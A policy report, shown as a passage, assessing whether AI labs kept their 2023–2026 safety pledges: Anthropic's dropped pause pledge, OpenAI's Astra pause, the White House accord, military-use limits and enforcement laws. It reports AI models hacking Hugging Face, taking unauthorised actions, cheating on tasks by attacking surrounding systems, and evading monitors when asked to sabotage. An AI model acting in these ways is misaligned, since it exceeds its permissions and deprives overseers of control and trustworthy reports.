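METR still listed the same 12 companies in December 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks, so a count made in late 2026 would not separate companies keeping a promise from those obeying the law. The base rate for voluntary behaviour should therefore come from the 2025 figures.

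### The review of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 a public radio programme reported that, according to a new third-party review, leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols" (Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026)). The review was almost certainly the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published that week by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI.

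Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). They used 37 indicators, according to *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), which also lists the grades for seven of the companies. The institute had graded six of those seven a year earlier.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
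| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Only xAI's grade fell over the year, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's rose. TIC's en la Web nevertheless argues that grades are falling because labs have withdrawn commitments they once used to win trust. The withdrawals are real, and Krishan describes companies reversing bans on military work and abandoning other red lines.

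The two findings are compatible because the index measures how good a company's safety practices look to experts, not whether the company kept its word. A company that never promised anything can get an F without breaking a pledge. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 and had the same grade that July as a year before, presumably because the experts gave it credit for other things. The panel may also have changed its standards between editions. The index's findings on particular commitments are therefore better evidence of whether labs are keeping their promises than the overall grade.

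The grades are more useful for comparing companies. Anthropic led in five of the six areas and had the best overall grade, but only a C+. The industry as a whole did badly on preparing for threats to human survival, as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also reported.

Companies can reasonably object that a campaigning organisation chose what to measure, and that they may drop a commitment to replace it with a better one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company's military work, which the panel had raised. When Bloomberg asked him about a report linking Anthropic's technology to a deadly strike on a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human kept the final decision. His answer addresses the company's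 limits but does not help outsiders find out what happened, which is the purpose of a pledge to report.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it; Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

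The accord has four points, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company is to adopt controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems. For internal monitoring, company staff are to have enough power to enforce those controls. An independent external auditor is then to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board is to review the internal and external auditors' reports.

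The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI's development.

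The companies were also already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company can keep that part of its pledge without changing anything, so an assessor should first record what each company was doing on 28 September 2026.

Opinions of the accord differ mostly on whether voluntary steps are worth having before laws exist. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation against the freedom innovation needs, including innovation in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a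 libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open.

Critics doubt that self-policing can work while the labs are racing one another. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited recent hacking incidents involving the labs' models as a reason to trust the companies less.

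One of those incidents shows how a lab can run tests without getting much safety from them. An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Executives wanted faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. An assessor who recorded only whether OpenAI tested its models would have marked its pledge to test as kept.

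### What has happened since the signing

The accord originally had no dates. The White House created a task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with the companies. The force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It had already taken its first action, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026).

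The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December 2026. The middle column below follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and the last column suggests how an outsider could check each item.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Ask who leads the team and whether it existed before the accord |
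| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Ask for the auditor's name and the scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Look for a published document with dates in it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Difficult, unless the company or its auditor publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Ask for the date of the meeting, though this item is a target and not a pledge |

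None of these pledges has an outcome yet. They are a clear improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, most of which had neither a date nor a test. An assessor should still look for each company's own statement, because this list comes from the government and a company could later say it had agreed to something slightly different.

The audit is the most important item and has the biggest gap. As Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met the deadline even if the first audit takes two years, by which time the models being audited may be obsolete. The reports also go to the company's own board, so unless the company publishes at least a summary, outsiders will learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

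An auditor who finds a problem also needs some way to get it fixed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, said two weeks before the signing that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wanted common measurement standards, a channel for reporting failed checks to outsiders, a duty to fix what the checks reveal, and clear responsibilities. The accord partly covers the last of these by assigning tasks to the auditor and the board, but it doesn't require anyone to fix the problems found.

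The government could check the companies' work itself, but its powers are limited and its independence is uncertain. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window in which companies can show their most capable models to national security agencies before release, but the agencies cannot block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety is supposed to be independent, but in the autumn its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A reviewer that answers to the politicians who negotiated the accord may find it awkward to announce that a signatory has broken it.

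The labs have kept making new pledges. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). In early December 2026 those three, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and others, signed ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Several companies have now made overlapping promises in 2023, 2024 and 2026, so they can easily answer a question about an old pledge by pointing to a new one.

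### OpenAI's date for an automated research intern

AI labs also set dates for automating their own work. On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He worded this as a target rather than a pledge, saying that OpenAI might "totally fail" at it but that the public had an interest in knowing about it.

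OpenAI set a clear date but did not clearly define "intern". It gave no list of tasks, success rate or comparison with human interns. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the 2028 system as one that could carry out larger research projects autonomously, so the intern would presumably handle smaller pieces of work under supervision.

On a loose reading, an intern is a system that follows a researcher's instructions to write code and run experiments. OpenAI was close to this when Altman spoke. A month earlier, it had reported that its coding model GPT-5-Codex could work alone on a large task for more than seven hours. Its models improved considerably over the following year, so on this reading OpenAI reached the goal by September 2026, but the goal was not very ambitious.

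A stricter reading of the target would require a system that can take a loosely described question, pursue it for weeks and save researchers more time than they spend supervising it. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what share of OpenAI's experiments the system ran, how often people had to redo its work and how much it sped up research. Only OpenAI has those records and knows how many chips the system used, so outsiders can't test whether it has met the target on this reading.

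OpenAI's products are a poor substitute for those records. The goal was internal, so OpenAI could meet it without releasing anything. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, two days before the deadline, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Altman said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The models available to the public that month may therefore have been well behind those OpenAI's researchers had.

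The March 2028 goal will be just as hard to grade unless OpenAI says beforehand what the automated researcher must be able to do. For instance, it could choose a set of research projects, have an outside evaluator keep them secret from the people training the system, and publish the results whether or not the system succeeds.

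## AI labs: pledges to stop or to refuse certain uses

A pledge to stop a training run or turn away a customer tests an AI lab's reliability more than a pledge to test its models and publish the results, because keeping it costs the lab money immediately, while testing and publishing can be done without losing a sale. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known pledge of this kind, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. That same week, however, it refused to drop a limit on military uses of those models, and the US government punished it for refusing.

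### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help produce a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not put the next level in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, so the pledge was vaguest for the models most likely to require a pause.

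As late as May 2025, Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy always had an exit clause, although that sentence does not mention it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces how Anthropic broadened the clause allowing it to loosen its restrictions. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" that might never have arisen, for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It promised in that case to press the US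 government to act. Ordinary competition could easily meet this later condition.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions, which makes it far easier to follow than most corporate pledges.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pledge to pause, with an exit clause for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exit clause, covering rivals with weaker safeguards |
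| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pledge to pause; new public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a reminder that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More outside control over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
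| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still the current version on 2 December 2026 |

The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, including software that screens requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says the policy pushed it to develop them. In 2024 it also admitted to small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

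But Anthropic tended to fix such problems by relaxing the rule. After the three-day delay, it extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing tests makes them worse. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it released version 2.2, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard noticeably easier to meet, because employees with access to a model are an obvious route for thieves.

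Anthropic's policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The case had to explain how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but it conceded that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and withdrew the promise of an affirmative case. It had also promised a report on the risk of sabotage by models of this strength, and it did publish one for Opus 4.6.

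### What replaced the pledge

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own promises include keeping ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological misuse, publishing a risk report every three to six months, and having a third party check each year whether it followed its main procedures. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

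The more demanding measures are now recommendations. They include security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves and, at certain thresholds, a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, but now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

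Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. Its early record on these goals is good. By April 2026 it had met two, neither of them difficult, by launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A much harder goal was to build an automated method for getting around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. By Anthropic's own assessment, published in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this in October 2026, almost three months early.

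The versions since February have mostly clarified the policy or added oversight. In version 3.1, Anthropic confirmed that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this isn't a pledge because any company is free to do that. Version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

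### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post accompanying version 3.0. It had expected clear thresholds but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. The post cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

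Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause is that if it stopped and its rivals did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Williams and Freund also report a less flattering reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Every lab that grades its own models has this problem. Dropping the pause removes the incentive, but having outsiders grade the models would also remove it.

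Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options: to keep the pledge and pause, which would have meant falling behind; to keep the pledge but use the exit clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk; or to drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency instead, which they prefer. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the transparency, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

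They reached their verdict partly because they already believed, before the change, that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. People who had taken the pledge at face value lost more. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it. As a result, some critics have lost trust in the company's promises.

Critics can call this change to Anthropic's policy a broken promise even if Anthropic never trained a model it had promised not to train. A promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Its defenders can answer that it always described the policy as a living document, gave its reasons in public and left its existing safeguards in place. Whether Anthropic kept its word depends on which promise is being assessed.

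| What Anthropic promised, on this reading | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| To apply ASL-3 safeguards once a model needed them | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| To pause if safeguards lagged, whatever rivals did | Openly dropped |
| To pause except in an extreme emergency (version 1.0) | Weakened before it was tested |
| To pause unless rivals passed a threshold with weaker safeguards (version 2.0) | Openly dropped |
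| To write an affirmative case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Weakened before it was tested |
| To follow whatever the current policy required | Impossible to test, since Anthropic can amend the policy |

Anthropic's pause pledge, as most people understood it, is best described as "openly dropped." Openly withdrawing a pledge does less harm than secretly breaking it, but withdrawing it shortly before it would be tested is nearly as bad a sign of whether Anthropic will keep the next limit that proves expensive.

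### Anthropic's pauses since it dropped the pledge

Within months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic nonetheless stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents that the company reported in late July 2026, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic disclosed the pause around the start of September. In mid-August it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

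On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Anthropic had put off its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, despite mounting criticism from AI safety advocates.

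These pauses weaken the argument that Anthropic could not realistically stop alone, but they don't refute it, because six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended halt the old policy might have required, and OpenAI had slowed down too. An assessor should also grade a pledge separately from a company's behaviour, because Anthropic paused in November 2026 without a pledge to do so and did not need to use the pledge it had in 2024.

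### What OpenAI promised about "Critical" models

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

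OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its safety framework removed the Medium level, and with it the release limit that the company had restated in May 2024. OpenAI explained that it had not used the lower levels in practice. OpenAI also stopped tracking the risk of mass persuasion under the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

The rewrite also included an exit clause for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second exit clause as Williams and Freund describe it, mainly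 because OpenAI could not use its clause in secret. However, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI did not promise to announce when this determines the outcome.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The safety group makes recommendations, which executives can reject, and a board committee oversees them. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow the framework when it released its first model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI said it had complied.

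OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, noted that the company had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

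### Why OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Shortly before the announcement, the company had disclosed that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Two possible reasons for a pause arose within weeks of each other, and accounts of the pause differ over which one mattered.

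Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. Altman also linked it to an existing promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety. On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), named both the breach and Astra as causes.

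Much of the disagreement disappears once the separate stoppages are listed.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | For two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | The breach |
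| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August | The possible Critical rating |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, attracted the most attention, but the dates suggest that the framework did not prompt it. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. A two-week pause that began then would have lasted until 20 August, but OpenAI was already describing it in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began before the finding about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, supports this by stating that the company paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems.

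The pause on Astra work that did not meet the new rules is better evidence that the pledge had some effect. Whether the pause was enough depends on how literally one reads "halt further development". OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. By 18 August, some training and testing that met the new rules was going ahead, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. Someone who thinks the halt should have begun when OpenAI first suspected it had a Critical model would say OpenAI partly kept the pledge.

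OpenAI can reasonably argue that it kept its pledge. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified its safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its suspicion that Astra was Critical. It did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, by which time it judged the safeguards sufficient. But on this reading the pledge demanded little, since a company can specify safeguards much faster than it can build them. OpenAI had separately promised that the safeguards would be adequate during development, and outsiders cannot check whether they were.

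OpenAI had forecast, but not pledged, that it would update the framework in time. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, although a possibly Critical model was already in its research systems. OpenAI was therefore deciding what its strictest rule required while under pressure to release the model that the rule covered.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had substantial evidence that the model was safe enough. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation, based on the Hugging Face breach, that gave a model a very hard task and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

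OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because Astra had more control over its written reasoning. When testers asked Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI promised to release such a model only once the risk was sufficiently low, so the release kept the pledge if OpenAI judged the risk correctly. The company did not claim to be using the exit clause for competition.

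Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without it. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify that its models behave as intended. If he is right, OpenAI's staff and the breach may have slowed the company as much as the framework did.

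### Limits on military use

Companies have also promised to refuse particular uses of their technology. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company rewrote the policy and dropped the phrase, as The Intercept reported. OpenAI kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission. By the end of that year it was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

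Google's limits lasted longer, for more than six and a half years. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

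On the outcome scale, OpenAI's limit counts as weakened and Google's as dropped. Neither company drew attention in its announcement to what it had removed. Google had at least honoured its promise earlier, at some cost, when it gave up the drone contract.

Anthropic worked with the military but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree.

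Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

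Anthropic therefore kept its limit when a powerful customer tested it. However, the limit on weapons is narrower than it sounds. Amodei argued that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. Anthropic could drop the limit without contradicting him if it decided that its models had become reliable enough. Outsiders know that Anthropic refused to sign, but they cannot see how soldiers use Claude on classified networks. Anthropic may not always know either, as Amodei's answer about the strike in Iran suggested.

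Anthropic has continued to revise its general rules for customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published in October, added controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

### Why Anthropic kept one limit and dropped the other

Cost explains part of the difference. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 2% of the roughly $14 billion a year it was then earning. A long pause in training would have put almost all of its future revenue at risk. But when Anthropic refused, it did not know how far the blacklisting would spread, and losing every customer with military business could have been very expensive.

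Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because other labs would carry on without it. The same reasoning could have justified giving way on weapons, since other labs would also supply the Pentagon, as OpenAI promptly did.

The two limits have different purposes, however. A pause is meant to make the world safer, and it achieves little if a competitor trains an equally dangerous model a month later. Anthropic's refusal to supply autonomous weapons keeps it from taking part in something it considers wrong or reckless, even if the Pentagon buys from someone else. A company that thinks this way could sincerely abandon a pledge to pause while still refusing to supply the weapons.

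How each commitment was tested probably mattered too. Hegseth set a public deadline and asked for a plain yes or no, so everyone would have known if Anthropic had given in, including employees who had joined because of its principles. Nobody outside the company could force a decision about the pause. Anthropic itself judged whether its models had crossed a threshold, and it could change the policy whenever it chose, with a long explanation. Refusing to build autonomous weapons may also win more admiration than delaying a product, but Anthropic still accepted losses by refusing.

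### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, to try to deal with the problem of rivals. Their proposal needs a measure every lab can apply, and they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one word or piece of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next word. If *p* is the probability that it gave to the word that actually came next, then:

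perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to the four words of a passage, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Models with lower perplexity have generally been more capable, so a limit would be a score that labs agree not to go below without further safeguards.

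Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because it is a single number that a lab can calculate with little computation. Researchers can also forecast it fairly well from the size of a model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it, so a lab would know before a training run whether the model was likely to cross the threshold. A perplexity threshold would avoid much of the ambiguity that Anthropic complained about when it gave up its own thresholds.

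Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan is well placed to judge perplexity as a measure, since he led the 2020 research showing that a closely related score improves predictably as models grow.

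The score depends on the text in the test, so a lab could do that by leaving similar text out of its training data, which would make a strong model look like a poor predictor. It could also run the test at whichever stage of training gives the most convenient result. An outside evaluator with a secret, varied set of texts could prevent some of this, but only with access to the model before training ended.

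Kaplan's other objection is harder to fix. He warned that the measure would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Under an agreement based on perplexity alone, a lab at the limit could therefore keep building more capable systems, using the kind of training that OpenAI had paused that summer. OpenAI had counted its most advanced reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work because they combine powerful models with tools and network access.

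## Which pledges a court, regulator or union can enforce

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to drop its pledge to pause, and OpenAI could decide for itself what "halt further development" required. Outsiders can force a company to keep a pledge only if a law or contract lets them. The first question for a safety pledge is whether a law requires the company to follow its own published policy. If one does, an enforcer has to prove only that the company broke the policy. Without such a law, the company may still have misled customers or investors illegally, but that takes more proof. A contract is usually the strongest protection, though few of the people who rely on a pledge have one.

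| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company broke its own safety framework or made a materially false statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually an order to stop, then large fines for breaking the order |
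| California's Unfair Competition Law | Prosecutors, and people who lost money | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A court order, repayment and, if prosecutors sue, up to $2,500 per violation |
| Federal securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A materially false statement; investors must also prove intent or recklessness, and a resulting loss | Damages or fines |
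| A union contract | The union | A breach of the contract | An arbitrator's order, sometimes with back pay |

### Laws that make AI companies follow their own policies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lists ten topics for the framework, such as danger thresholds and protection against model theft, but the company chooses the actual rules.

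Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, though rivals, customers and campaigners can file complaints with that office. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the law's scope and a far smaller share for the leading labs. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the authorities and sue if the company retaliates. If they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated them the same way without the report.

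SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore doesn't cover pledges about jobs, launch dates or shares of computing power unless the company puts them in its framework. It also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would probably not help anyone enforce Anthropic's limits on military use.

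A company can still change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, so SB 53 holds a company to its current rules without stopping it from loosening them. The justification may not mention everything that changed, either. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, measures how much these explanations omit:

silent revision rate = material changes the developer's account does not identify ÷ all material changes

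If a company weakens four commitments and mentions only one of the changes, the omission rate is 75%. According to the study, readers cannot easily follow the revisions, and the omissions are not random. An assessor should therefore compare the old and new versions directly.

The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

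New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Companies above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

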